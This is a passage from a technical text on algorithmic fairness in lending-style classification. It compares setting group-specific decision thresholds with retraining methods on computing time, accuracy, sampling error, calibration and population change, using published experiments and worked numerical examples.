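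The experiments compared FairBayes with two in-processing methods that must be retrained for every setting. Exact Pareto Optimal search (EPO) steers training towards a chosen ratio between a prediction loss and a disparity loss. FairBiNN divides one network into accuracy layers and fairness layers and updates them in turn. The user sets the strength of the fairness updates. All times below are in seconds, averaged over five runs.

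| Dataset | FairBayes, training | FairBayes, new setting | EPO, each setting | FairBiNN, each setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1,780 | 0.051 | 4,580 | 2,240 |
| UTKFace | 565 | 0.010 | 1,490 | 767 |
| Adult | 75 | 0.016 | 115 | 102 |
| COMPAS | 49 | 0.006 | 67 | 55 |

On CelebA, ten settings would take almost 13 hours with EPO and over 6 hours with FairBiNN, but half an hour with FairBayes. On Adult, they would take about 19 minutes with EPO, 17 minutes with FairBiNN and 75 seconds with FairBayes. For ten settings, FairBayes is 11 to 26 times as fast across the four datasets.

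These factors assume one run per setting. EPO and FairBiNN do not take a tolerance as input, so the ten runs produce ten points on the curve that may not match the chosen tolerances. Reaching each chosen tolerance could take several runs.

Threshold search time also grows much more slowly than training time. Training took 24 times as long on CelebA as on Adult, while the search took only three times as long. CelebA has about four times as many cases, and search time depends on the number of cases. It doesn't depend on how complicated each case is, because the search uses only one score per case, even for an image with thousands of pixels. Jang and colleagues make the same point about GSTAR, their own thresholding method, which needs no more computation when there are more variables per person.

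### Measured times for exponentiated gradient

Cruz and Hardt compared many fairness methods on much larger tables, including ACSIncome, which covers 1.6 million people. Their main models were gradient boosting machines, which combine many small decision trees. Every job ran on a single processor core without a graphics card.

On ACSIncome, exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as training the ordinary model. On some other datasets, both exponentiated gradient and grid search took up to a hundred times as long. Even at ten times the training time, a lender trying ten tolerances would wait about 100 times as long as with thresholding. The two methods also needed more memory, and Cruz and Hardt gave each of those jobs 64 gigabytes, compared with at least 16 for the others.

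Other methods were much faster. The two pre-processing methods in the study took longer than ordinary training, but less than ten times as long. FairGBM, which builds fairness constraints into gradient boosting, took only slightly longer to train than the ordinary model. For a single tolerance, then, FairGBM and thresholding take about the same computing time.

Thresholding added little computing time. Most of the extra time went to scoring the held-out data, and the linear program that chose the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

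The whole study trained 11,000 models and used 20,526 processor hours, or about two weeks on a machine with 64 cores. Half of the jobs finished within 10.3 minutes, but the average was 112 minutes because some methods, such as exponentiated gradient, took much longer than the rest.

### When retraining costs little more

Thresholding saves the least time for a lender who needs only one setting, knows it in advance and can reach it in one training run. In Sakata and Fukuchi's timings, a single run of EPO or FairBiNN took between 1.1 and 2.6 times as long as ordinary training. On COMPAS, choosing thresholding over FairBiNN would save 6 seconds.

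Parallel computing also narrows the gap in waiting time. A lender with ten graphics cards can train ten models, each with a different value of λ, in the time it takes to train one, though this still uses as much computing as training them one after another. Bisection does not benefit in the same way because each step depends on the previous result.

Ţifrea and colleagues keep the original model fixed and train a separate module, whose output they add to the original score. The training loss penalises both disparity and large departures from the original scores. Changing λ requires retraining the module but not the model. For a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, they prove that this gives exactly the same result as retraining the whole model with the same disparity penalty. In that case the module has as many parameters as the model, so the method saves little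 computing time. It saves more when a small module corrects a large network. The proof doesn't cover that case, but their experiments found similar trade-offs.

The module still requires a training run for each setting, unlike a threshold search, and λ is still not a tolerance. But it does not need anyone's group as an input to make a decision, and it can correct a model that the lender can query but not modify.

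### One network for every setting

You Only Train Once (YOTO) avoids repeated training by training a single network that takes λ as an extra input. Taufiq and colleagues applied it to fairness in 2024. At each training step, the program draws a new λ at random and uses it to weight the penalty on disparity. A small additional network turns λ into multipliers and shifts for the main network's internal features. After training, the user can enter any λ and get decisions suited to it.

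In Sakata and Fukuchi's tests, training YOTO took 1,770 seconds on CelebA and 79 seconds on Adult, almost the same as training an ordinary model. For ten settings, thresholding no longer has an advantage in training time.

The methods also differ, though by less, in how long they take at test time. Retraining with a new λ changes the scores, so the network has to process everyone again. On the CelebA test images, this took about 5 seconds per setting, or 50 seconds for ten. FairBayes took 5.5 seconds for all ten settings because it scored the images once and then compared the scores with ten pairs of thresholds.

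Sakata and Fukuchi list the time for changing YOTO's setting as zero, but this holds only if the user already knows which λ to enter. To reach particular tolerances in their experiments, they had to search for λ by bisection, processing the held-out images again at each step. If the held-out set were as large as the test set, ten steps for each of ten tolerances would take about 500 seconds, while FairBayes makes the same ten changes in half a second.

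YOTO may also need a larger network. Sakata and Fukuchi cite a finding by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who developed the original method, that a YOTO network typically has to be about twice as wide to match networks trained separately for each setting. Doubling the width of a fully connected network roughly quadruples the calculations between its inner layers, and the lender has to run these extra calculations every time it scores an applicant.

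Sakata and Fukuchi's own method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, also trains once and keeps the ordinary threshold search. It trains the network so that moving the thresholds reduces accuracy less. Training took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long as with FairBayes, and changing the tolerance afterwards was just as fast. On CelebA, the extra 20 minutes of training is less than the time FairBiNN needs for one additional setting.

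### Large pretrained models

The argument for avoiding retraining seems strongest for the largest models. Sakata and Fukuchi imagine a company that sets a tolerance for a large language model and then faces stricter guidelines a few months later. They argue that retraining the entire model just to change the tolerance would be far too expensive.

The largest experiment used ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters. Modern language models are far larger, and none of the experiments measured computing time at that scale. The formula for computing time applies at any size, so a model that takes a month to train would need at least ten months of computing for ten settings if each one required full retraining.

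But few users would retrain a large model from scratch for this purpose. In their experiments on Adult, Sakata and Fukuchi followed the usual alternative and used TARTE, a model already trained on many tables, unchanged to convert each person's data into numerical features. All the methods then trained only a small network on those features, which is why even EPO needed less than two minutes per setting.

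For a lender that works this way, C is the computing time needed to train the small network, not the large model. Thresholding is still faster by the same factor, but it may save minutes instead of months. The saving is much larger if good accuracy requires adjusting the large model itself for each setting.

Access to the training process can matter more than computing time, and not only for lenders that buy their scores. Ţifrea and colleagues point to automated training platforms, which often give users little or no control over the training objective.

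### Costs that the timings leave out

Training times usually exclude tuning, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate or the number of trees. Cruz and Hardt trained every method with 50 random combinations of settings. A lender that did this for thresholding would train 50 models, keep the most accurate and then set thresholds for any number of tolerances. With a penalty method, the best combination may change with λ, so ten values of λ could take 500 trainings. That is still ten times as many as thresholding needs, but the difference is 450 trainings, compared with 9 without tuning.

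Thresholding needs held-out data that the lender could otherwise have used for training. In practice this disadvantage is often small, because retraining methods also need held-out data to choose λ and check the disparity. Cruz and Hardt set aside 20% of their data for validation and used it both to choose among models and to set thresholds.

A more lasting drawback of group-specific thresholds is that the lender must know every new applicant's group. The lender has to ask for this information, store it securely and decide what to do when someone declines to answer. Training with a penalty or an adversary can produce a model that uses group membership only during training, so the lender needs it for past applicants but not for new ones. Ţifrea and colleagues consider the need for group data at decision time a serious practical obstacle to existing post-processing methods.

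Retraining requires the lender to keep the full training data and working training code for as long as it may want to change the setting. With thresholding, as Jang and colleagues point out, the lender can delete the training data once the model is ready. Their method can work from a summary of each group's score distribution, without individual records.

The population also changes over time, so thresholds that once gave equal selection rates may stop doing so and need updating. At the speeds measured on CelebA, a year of monthly updates would take less than a second of searching, plus the time to score recent cases, while retraining FairBiNN every month would take about seven and a half hours. The lender can update thresholds for demographic parity as soon as new applications arrive, but for equal opportunity it has to wait until it knows who repaid.

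New thresholds are enough if only the mix of applicants has changed and the scores are still calibrated. If the link between applicants' data and repayment has changed, the lender has to retrain the model under either approach, and thresholding saves only the repeated runs and the extra time per run.

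## Accuracy compared with methods that retrain the model

The saving in computing time is worth little if group-specific thresholds lead to noticeably worse decisions than retraining does. In theory, whether they do depends on how close the model's scores are to the true probabilities. Experiments on tabular data mostly favour thresholding, but the results on photographs are less clear.

### Why good scores are enough

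Hardt and colleagues showed that a lender who knows each applicant's true probability of repayment can reach the best fair rule by adjusting the scores alone, for any fairness measure that depends only on decisions, groups and outcomes. Suppose another rule uses all of an applicant's data. The lender can pick a random person from the same group with the same true probability, and give the applicant the decision that the other rule would give that person. The true probability contains everything the data reveal about repayment, so both rules have the same error rates in each group.

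Hardt and colleagues also proved a version of their result for scores that only approximate the true probabilities. It uses four sets of people: the repayers and the defaulters in each group. For each set and each possible threshold, there is a gap between the share of people whose score is above the threshold and the share whose true probability is above it. If d is the largest of these gaps, the best equalized-odds rule built from the scores has an expected loss at most 2√2 · d above the best possible. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

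The proof starts from the best fair rule, under which both groups have the same true and false positive rates. If the lender applies the same thresholds to the estimated scores, each rate moves by at most d, but the two groups' rates may no longer match. The lender can bring them together, at values between the two groups' rates, by mixing one group's rule with approving everybody and the other's with approving nobody. Both rates are then still within d of the best fair rule's. The plain error rate is an average of the share of defaulters approved and the share of repayers refused, so it rises by at most d, which is a tighter bound than the general one. If d is 2 percentage points, the lender loses at most 2 points of accuracy.

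Unfortunately, the lender cannot measure d, because it never sees the true probabilities.

### A model that throws away what fairness needs

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed an example where adjusting a trained model does very badly. In a lending version of it, half of 1,000 applicants would repay. Group membership matches the outcome for 90% of the 1,000, and credit record matches it for 80%.

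| Group | Credit record | Would repay | Would default | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 360 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 1 | Poor | 90 | 40 | 0.69 |
| 0 | Good | 40 | 90 | 0.31 |
| 0 | Poor | 10 | 360 | 0.03 |

Approving everyone with a good record gives both groups a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, which satisfies equalized odds exactly. The error rate is 20%.

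Now suppose the lender trains a model only to make as few errors as possible. The best such model approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, and its error rate is 10%. It doesn't use the credit record, because the record never changes which outcome is more likely. If the lender then adjusts this model for fairness using only its yes-or-no output and the group, the lender can't distinguish between applicants in the same group. Equalized odds then requires giving all applicants the same chance of a loan, which raises the error rate to 50%.

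The gap can be even larger. Woodworth and colleagues prove that for every ε below 1/4, if group membership is wrong for a share ε of people and the credit record is wrong for a share 2ε, the fair rule has an error rate of at most 2ε, while the corrected model's error rate stays at 50%.

The failure disappears if the lender keeps the scores. Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0, applied to the true probabilities in the table, approve exactly the people with good records. The failure comes from the training loss. Minimizing the number of errors does not lead a model to the true probabilities, and neither does hinge loss, which support vector machines use, in this example. Squared error and log loss do.

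Even a suitable loss is not enough if the model is too simple. Suppose the lender wants a scorecard with only one variable and fits it by minimizing squared error. Using the group gives an average squared error of 0.09 and using the credit record gives 0.16, so the lender picks the group. The scores are then 0.9 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 0. These scores are calibrated within each group, but no choice of thresholds can recover the information in the credit record. Here d is 80 points, so the theorem of Hardt and colleagues guarantees almost nothing. Woodworth and colleagues found the same problem in linear models with a limit on the total size of their weights, a common way to prevent overfitting.

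The two results are therefore compatible. Thresholding is nearly optimal when the scores are close to the true probabilities given all the data, which requires a suitable loss and a flexible enough model. Woodworth and colleagues consider this too much to expect from limited data, and conclude that fairness has to be part of training. Their own procedure trains with an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then corrects the result on the other half. They also argue that training with a fairness constraint is computationally intractable in general. For linear models, they propose a weaker fairness condition based on correlations, under which training first and correcting afterwards loses no accuracy.

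Sakata and Fukuchi expect the same limitation to apply to fairness measures other than equalized odds. In this example it also applies to demographic parity, but the loss of accuracy is smaller. Even the best rule under demographic parity has an error rate of 43%, compared with 50% for the corrected model.

### Eleven thousand models on tabular data

Cruz and Hardt tested how often real models resemble the counterexample for equalized odds. They used five large datasets from a US census survey, with tasks such as predicting income, commuting time and employment, and ran each one with four racial groups and again with two. A smaller dataset on the use of medical services brought the number of settings to 11.

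In each setting they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 methods. Four were ordinary methods: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these with a fairness method that changes the data or the training, such as exponentiated gradient or FairGBM.

Cruz and Hardt corrected two errors that had made thresholding look worse in earlier comparisons. One was that researchers usually set thresholds to reach exact equality, while the rival methods left some disparity and so kept more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt instead used their linear program to set thresholds that gave the same disparity as each rival method.

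The other error is to ignore differences between the underlying models. A rival method that starts from a better neural network may perform better for that reason alone. To separate the effect of the model from that of the fairness method, Cruz and Hardt introduced unprocessing, which takes a fairness-trained model and sets each group's threshold to maximize accuracy, with no limit on disparity. This shows how good the model's scores are once the fairness requirement is removed.

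Suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a disparity of 30 points, and a fairness-trained model is 77% accurate with a disparity of 5 points. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fairness-trained model's accuracy to 79%, the ordinary model probably has the better scores, and setting thresholds on those scores for a disparity of 5 points should give at least 77% accuracy. If unprocessing raises it to 81%, the lender should set its thresholds on the fairness-trained model's scores instead.

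Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one, regardless of its disparity. They then set that model's thresholds for disparity tolerances one point apart and measured the results on separate test data. In all 11 settings, the resulting classifiers matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within the 95% confidence intervals.

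With four racial groups, the best model was plain gradient boosting on two of the five census datasets. On two others, it was gradient boosting trained on data from which a pre-processing step had removed correlations with race, and on the fifth it came from grid search. The study therefore supports setting thresholds on the best scores available, however the lender obtained them.

That pattern is only weak evidence that fairness training improves scores. Of the 300 gradient boosting models on each dataset, 250 used some fairness method, so a fairness-trained model would often come first by chance. On the income data, models from exponentiated gradient and FairGBM ended up in the same range of accuracy and disparity as ordinary models after unprocessing. Fairness training seems to have mainly changed those models' decision thresholds, with little effect on the quality of their scores.

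Some of the 11 settings were also easy because they left little disparity for any fairness method to fix. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model had a disparity below 10 points on four of the five census datasets, and below one point on two of them. The medical dataset was a harder test because of its size, about 49,000 people, but its confidence intervals were wide.

Picking the most accurate model can also go wrong in principle. In the example from Woodworth and colleagues, a scorecard could use only the group or only the credit record. After unprocessing, both scorecards approve everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, so both are 90% accurate and accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. Under equalized odds, the group scorecard is 50% accurate and the credit scorecard 80%. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge such counterexamples but found none in their data. They suggest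 that gradient boosting gets close to the true probabilities on tables of this kind. They did not test images or text.

### Accuracy on Adult and on simulated data

In a 2022 manuscript, Zeng and colleagues compared the accuracy of FairBayes with that of several other methods on the Adult dataset. All the methods used the same small neural network design, and the results are averages over 20 runs. Disparities are in percentage points.

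| Method | Accuracy, demographic parity | Disparity | Accuracy, equal opportunity | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBayes, δ = 0 | 83.2% | 0.3 | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Kernel density penalty | 84.0% | 5.4 | 83.8% | 3.2 |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 7.2 | 75.6% | 6.8 |

FairBayes had higher accuracy and lower disparity than adversarial training under both fairness measures. Adversarial training was also unstable. Under demographic parity, the standard deviation of its disparity was 8.5 points, larger than the average disparity.

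For equal opportunity, FairBayes was more accurate than the kernel density penalty and had less disparity. For demographic parity, it was 0.8 points less accurate but had 5 points less disparity. Cruz and Hardt warn about this mismatch in tolerance, and these two rows alone cannot show which method is better. Zeng and colleagues therefore also drew the whole trade-off curve between accuracy and disparity for each method. FairBayes had the best curve on Adult, and it was no longer less accurate when they allowed it more disparity. They suggest that the kernel density method loses some accuracy because it replaces both the disparity and its absolute value with smooth approximations.

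Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested their resampling, cost-sensitive and thresholding methods on simulated data, where they could calculate the best possible accuracy. They trained logistic regression on 10,000 cases and tested it on 5,000. Under demographic parity with no disparity allowed, the best possible accuracy was 72.7%, and all three methods reached 72.2%. With disparities of up to 10, 20 or 30 points allowed, each method was within 0.1 points of the best possible accuracy. Under equal opportunity and predictive equality, the three methods were within 0.1 points of one another.

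Theory predicts a tie here, because all three methods aim for the same rule and logistic regression has the right form for these simulated data, so refitting the model adds nothing. The result might differ with a model that is too simple for its data, because resampling or reweighting could then make the model fit best near the new thresholds, where accuracy matters most for the decisions.

In their 2024 paper, Zeng and colleagues also compare their three methods with six existing ones, two from each of the three stages, on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of law school admissions. They conclude that their methods "compare favorably".

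### A less favourable result on photographs

Sakata and Fukuchi obtained a more mixed result for demographic parity. They ran each method with ten settings, plotted accuracy against disparity for each setting, and summarised the ten points by their hypervolume. To calculate it, they first rescaled accuracy and disparity to run from 0 to 1 across all the methods. Each point defines a rectangle between it and the worst corner of the plot, where accuracy is lowest and disparity highest. Hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, so a larger value is better.

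Suppose a method has one point with accuracy 0.9 and disparity 0.6, and another with accuracy 0.5 and disparity 0.2. The rectangles have areas of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. They overlap in an area of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the hypervolume is 0.56. (In the actual calculation, the corner lies slightly further out, so that extreme points count too.)

A method can have a large hypervolume and still give poor results at some settings, because a point adds nothing to the hypervolume if it lies inside a better point's rectangle. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore added an inverted hypervolume, measured from the best corner, so it grows when a method produces poor points. The table gives hypervolume first and inverted hypervolume in brackets. EPO and FairBiNN are the two methods that retrain for each setting, and Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB) is Sakata and Fukuchi's method.

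| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.77 (0.46) | 0.69 (0.38) | 0.73 (0.26) | 0.82 (0.23) |
| UTKFace | 0.85 (0.44) | 0.89 (0.26) | 0.82 (0.16) | 0.86 (0.10) |
| Adult | 0.72 (0.48) | 0.76 (0.35) | 0.79 (0.25) | 0.80 (0.25) |
| COMPAS | 0.82 (0.22) | 0.84 (0.22) | 0.76 (0.17) | 0.82 (0.14) |

By hypervolume, plain thresholding beat both retraining methods on Adult, trailed EPO on CelebA, and trailed both on UTKFace and COMPAS. Its inverted hypervolume was lower than theirs on all four datasets. On every dataset, it also did better on both measures than YOTO, the single network that takes the setting as an input, although the two were nearly tied on inverted hypervolume for UTKFace.

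Most of these differences in hypervolume are uncertain, because each figure averages only five runs. If we treat the runs as independent, FairBiNN's lead over FairBayes on UTKFace is almost five times its standard error, but none of the other seven gaps between FairBayes and the two retraining methods is more than twice its standard error.

The rescaling also makes the size of a gap hard to interpret. A difference of 0.07 could be several percentage points of accuracy on one dataset and a fraction of a point on another.

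### Training features for later thresholds

Guidance to Fairest-Boundary tries to improve the scores before anyone sets thresholds. It uses a formula for how much accuracy the lender regains by loosening the tolerance. In the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities, full parity raised group 1's threshold from 0.5 to 0.58, so the lender rejected people between those values. Approving someone with a probability of 0.57 instead of rejecting them adds 0.14 expected correct decisions, while approving someone at 0.51 adds only 0.02. As the tolerance loosens, the threshold moves back from 0.58 towards 0.5, and the lender approves the people closest to 0.58 first.

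Sakata and Fukuchi conclude that the trade-off improves when the people between the two thresholds cluster near the full-parity threshold. A small increase in the tolerance then restores more of the lost accuracy.

The network has two parts. The earlier layers turn each person's data into features, and the last layers turn the features into a score. Training adjusts the last layers only to improve prediction. It adjusts the earlier layers both to improve prediction and to move scores that fall between the ordinary threshold and the full-parity threshold closer to the full-parity threshold, with a weight that balances the two aims. The full-parity threshold shifts as the features change, so the program recalculates it throughout training.

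The formula describes only the accuracy regained relative to full parity. Moving someone from 0.51 to 0.57 increases what the lender gains by approving that person later, but it also increases the loss from refusing them under full parity. We therefore need the experiments to tell whether the method improves accuracy at strict tolerances.

GFB had a higher average hypervolume than FairBayes on all four datasets, most clearly on CelebA. On COMPAS, GFB averaged 0.82 and FairBayes 0.76, but the median difference between paired runs was only 0.002, so a few runs account for most of the gain. GFB also beat EPO on three datasets and FairBiNN on two.

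This success suggests that the ordinary scores on photographs could be improved. GFB also uses thresholds as its final step, so this isn't evidence against doing so.

### Can the conflicting results be reconciled?

Cruz and Hardt found no method that beat thresholding, while Sakata and Fukuchi found at least one with a larger hypervolume than thresholding on three of four datasets. Different network designs probably don't explain the disagreement, because Sakata and Fukuchi started every method from the same pretrained network on each dataset. They also chose the FairBayes model, but not the EPO model, by its hypervolume on validation data, which should have improved FairBayes's result on the final measure.

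The networks may still have produced scores of different quality. Sakata and Fukuchi set thresholds on the ordinary model but left out unprocessing, which would have meant also setting them on the models from EPO and FairBiNN. If FairBiNN learned better scores on UTKFace, thresholds on those scores might do at least as well as FairBiNN. The result would then agree with Cruz and Hardt's claim, which concerns the best scores from any training method.

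The number of models probably also matters. The ten FairBayes points in a run all come from one trained model, while those of EPO and FairBiNN come from ten, some of which will be better than others by luck. Hypervolume depends mostly on the best of them. This fits the results in the table, where the retraining methods often have a large hypervolume but many poor points. In a fairer test, the lender would also train ten ordinary models and set thresholds on the one most accurate on validation data.

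The training loss could be another cause. One appendix of Sakata and Fukuchi's paper lists log loss for FairBayes, while another lists focal loss for every method. Focal loss gives less weight to cases that the model already classifies well, and it pulls scores towards 1/2. With a common setting, a true probability of 0.60 becomes a score of about 0.54. The threshold formula assumes that scores equal true probabilities, so focal loss breaks that assumption. The harm should be small, because near 1/2 the loss shrinks all distances from 1/2 by about the same proportion, and the search still divides the shift between the groups in nearly the right ratio.

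The two studies also use different data. The other study's results on Adult, its closest match to the census tables that Cruz and Hardt used, agree with theirs. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because other researchers had found measurement biases in it, and cases where the inputs reveal the outcome. On photographs, a network's predictions may be much further from the true probabilities than those of gradient boosting on a large table, and in that case retraining can in theory do better. The studies also use different fairness measures, so neither directly tests the other's claim.

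FairBiNN's lead on UTKFace is the only result that is unlikely to be due to chance. Checking whether it comes from better scores would require no further training. One could score the held-out photographs with the existing FairBiNN models, unprocess the models on those data, and set thresholds on the most accurate one. If the results matched FairBiNN's own, a lender could train with FairBiNN once and adjust only the thresholds whenever the tolerance changed.

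## Checking the thresholds on new data

Thresholds that give two groups equal selection rates on held-out data rarely give exactly equal rates for the next thousand applicants. The difference may arise because the scores are wrong, the sample is too small, the population has changed, or the records put people in the wrong group. Each cause has a different remedy, so the lender has to find out which one applies.

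### Miscalibrated scores

To check calibration, the lender can sort each group's held-out applicants into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share who repaid. In a band of 100 people, the observed share has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so small differences may be due to chance.

Wrong scores can lower accuracy without bringing the disparity back. Take the earlier example in which group 1's repayment probabilities run evenly from 0.2 to 1 and group 0's from 0 to 0.8, and suppose the model overstates every group 0 score by 0.1. The search for demographic parity then ends at thresholds of 0.54 for group 1 and 0.44 for group 0. Both selection rates are 57.5%, because the search equalises approval rates whether or not the scores are right. But parity lowers accuracy by 1.40 percentage points, compared with 1.20 when the scores are right, because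 the search divides the threshold shift badly between the groups.

Equal opportunity is more vulnerable if the lender estimates true positive rates from the scores instead of counting known repayers. In the same example, a search using these estimates ends with an estimated gap of zero, but the actual true positive rates are 75% in group 1 and 80% in group 0.

Xian and Zhao prove a general version of this split for LinearPost, which uses predicted risks of error and probabilities of group membership. If only the predicted risks are wrong, parity still holds, and the extra error is at most the average size of the mistakes in those risks, summed over the possible decisions. Wrong group probabilities can worsen parity and reduce accuracy, and the possible loss of accuracy grows as the tolerance shrinks. For equal opportunity, the "group" is the set of people who belong to group a and would repay,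 so bad repayment scores can worsen parity too.

The usual remedy is to recalibrate the scores on held-out outcomes. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones, and isotonic regression fits a rising staircase. Xian and Zhao compared LinearPost with and without recalibration, using rules that did not take group membership as an input. Recalibration often made the decisions fairer, more accurate or both, but the gains were not consistent across datasets, models and fairness measures.

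Recalibrating each group with its own rising curve also leaves the order of applicants within the group unchanged. It can help the search divide the shift better, but it can't correct a model's poor ranking of applicants within a group.

### Sampling error

Suppose now that the scores are perfect, and that thresholds of 0.58 and 0.38 really do give both groups a selection rate of 52.5%. The lender tests them on 600 new people from group 1 and 400 from group 0. The standard error of the measured gap is

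√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/600 + 1/400)) = 0.032,

or 3.2 points. A measured gap of 6 points in either direction would be unremarkable, although the true gap is zero. With ten times as many people in each group, the standard error falls to 1.0 point.

The same noise affects the search for thresholds. If the lender sets the thresholds on a sample of 1,000 people, the search makes the gap in that sample zero, but the true gap is typically about 3 points from zero. A test set of the same size adds its own noise, so the gap the lender measures on new data has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points.

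A tolerance makes this worse because the search stops as soon as the held-out gap falls to δ, so the true gap is about as likely to be above δ as below it. Consistent with this, the average gap in selection rates in Jiang and Dobriban's experiments equalled the tolerance of 5 points on both datasets, so a large share of the random splits exceeded it. The standard deviation across splits was 3 points on COMPAS and 1 point on the much larger ACSIncome.

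The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. It is 5.3 points with 900 people from one group and 100 from the other, but 3.2 points with 500 from each. A lender that can choose the test sample should therefore include extra people from the smaller group.

The check for equal opportunity uses only the people who repay, who number about 360 of the 600 people in one group and 160 of the 400 in the other. At a true positive rate of 72.8%, the standard error of the gap between the groups is 4.2 points, and the lender needs about 1.7 times as many applicants to bring it back to 3.2 points.

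Comparing more groups widens the gap between the highest and lowest measured selection rates by chance alone. If five groups of 200 people each all have a true selection rate of 52.5%, that gap will average about 8 percentage points.

### Searching to a stricter tolerance

The lender can allow for sampling error by searching with a stricter tolerance than the one it must meet. Hou and Zhang (2024) base a guarantee on this idea in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*. The lender picks an acceptable chance of failure, say 5%, and computes a margin ε large enough that, with 95% probability, the held-out gap and the true gap differ by at most ε for every value of the shift parameter at once. It then looks for the smallest shift that brings the held-out gap down to δ − ε.

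The margin has to cover every shift because the search uses the data to choose one, and the chosen shift may look good only by luck. A single margin can cover them all because the candidate rules differ in only one number, which limits how closely the choice can fit noise.

The true gap is then within δ with at least 95% probability, for any model and any distribution of applicants. This guarantee requires scores without ties, a tolerance of at least 2ε, and data that were not used in training and come from the same population as future applicants.

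The margin in the proof is very large. For equal opportunity, each group adds about 189/√n to it, where n is the number of known repayers in that group. A lender with a tolerance of 10 points needs a margin of at most 5 points, which would take about 57 million known repayers in each group. Hou and Zhang explain that they were not looking for the tightest margin. In their experiments they used a much smaller one, which their proof does not cover. It is about 1.73/√n, where n now counts all known repayers, so it comes to 2.7 points for 4,000 repayers.

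They tested this smaller margin on Adult, using equal opportunity between men and women as the fairness criterion and data on 16,000 people to set the thresholds. For comparison, they ran the Fair Plug-In Rule of Zeng and colleagues, which has no margin. The table gives results over 100 repetitions, with gaps in percentage points.

| Tolerance | With margin: average gap | With margin: 95th percentile | With margin: error rate | Plug-in: average gap | Plug-in: 95th percentile | Plug-in: error rate |
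|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 15.1% | 5.8 | 11.5 | 15.0% |
| 6 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 15.1% | 7.6 | 12.4 | 15.0% |
| 8 | 5.3 | 11.2 | 15.0% | 8.4 | 13.8 | 15.0% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 12.4 | 15.0% | 9.3 | 13.5 | 15.0% |

The margin reduced the gap at every tolerance and raised the error rate by at most 0.1 points. But the gap's 95th percentile was always above the tolerance, so the smaller margin did not achieve 95% reliability. Some of the excess may be noise in the test data, since few women in Adult have high incomes. The plug-in rule exceeded the tolerance even on average, except when the tolerance was 10 points. Hou and Zhang say it controls the gap less well because it measures the gap using scores instead of known outcomes.

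In a simulation with a tolerance of 8 points and only 1,000 people for setting the thresholds, the margin reduced the 95th percentile to 7.8 points, from 25.2 with the plug-in rule. It also raised the error rate from 17.9% to 18.3%.

Zhang had already worked on such guarantees with Puheng Li and James Zou in FaiREE, a 2022 method based on ranks. If the threshold is the 100th highest score among 400 people in a group, about 25% of new people in that group will score above it, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, whatever the distribution of the scores. FaiREE uses this to discard pairs of thresholds that are too likely to break the tolerance, then keeps the remaining pair with the lowest estimated error. Hou and Zhang's method also covers rules that do not use group membership.

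A lender that does not need a formal proof can use a margin of 1.645 standard errors, which leaves roughly a 5% chance of exceeding the tolerance. In the worked example, with 10,000 held-out people and a tolerance of 5 points, the lender would search for thresholds with a measured gap of at most 3.3 points and lose an extra 0.13 points of accuracy. With only 1,000 people, the margin is 5.3 points, which is more than the tolerance itself, and even a search for exact parity would leave about a 12% chance that the true gap is above 5 points.

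### Thresholds set on the training data

Setting thresholds this way assumes that the people whose scores are used were not in the model's training data. A model flexible enough to memorise its training data gives every repayer in those data a score near 1, so the true positive rate is near 100% in both groups at almost any threshold. A search for thresholds that give equal opportunity then finds no disparity and leaves both at 1/2, however unequal the rates are on new applicants. The warning sign is a gap between the groups' true positive rates, or an error rate, that is much smaller on the training data than on other data.

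A lender with too little data to set some aside can use cross-fitting. The lender divides the data into five parts, trains a model on four of them and scores the fifth, then repeats this until everyone has a score from a model trained without their data. It sets the thresholds on these scores and trains the final model on all the data. The final model's scores will differ slightly from those used to set the thresholds, so the lender still needs a separate test.

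Held-out data can become less reliable when it is reused. If a lender tries 20 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap on held-out data, that gap is small partly by chance. Xian and Zhao saw a related problem at very strict tolerances, where LinearPost has to fit its weights closely to one sample and the improvement may not carry over to new people. They recommend using separate data to recalibrate scores and to set weights, but they used the same data for both in their experiments.

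### When the population changes

A threshold that meets its target overall can miss it by a wide margin at one hospital. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life* describes a model for three hospitals. Its developers chose a threshold of 0.355 so that 75% of the patients above it would die within 60 days of admission. At the Brooklyn hospital, the figure was 92%. The shared threshold was too high there, and a lower one would have identified more patients while still meeting the 75% target. The paper compares hospitals rather than protected groups, but differences in score distributions affect both in the same way.

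Changes over time have the same effect as moving to a new place. Suppose the finances of group 0 improve, so its repayment probabilities now range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the scores correctly reflect this. Under the old thresholds of 0.58 for group 1 and 0.38 for group 0, the selection rate for group 0 rises from 52.5% to 65%, while the rate for group 1 stays at 52.5%. A new search gives thresholds of 0.54 for group 1 and 0.44 for group 0.

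The scores are the same as in the miscalibration example, so the thresholds are too. The lender therefore needs repayment records to tell whether group 0 has become more creditworthy or the model has started to overrate the group, and it should check them before relying on new thresholds.

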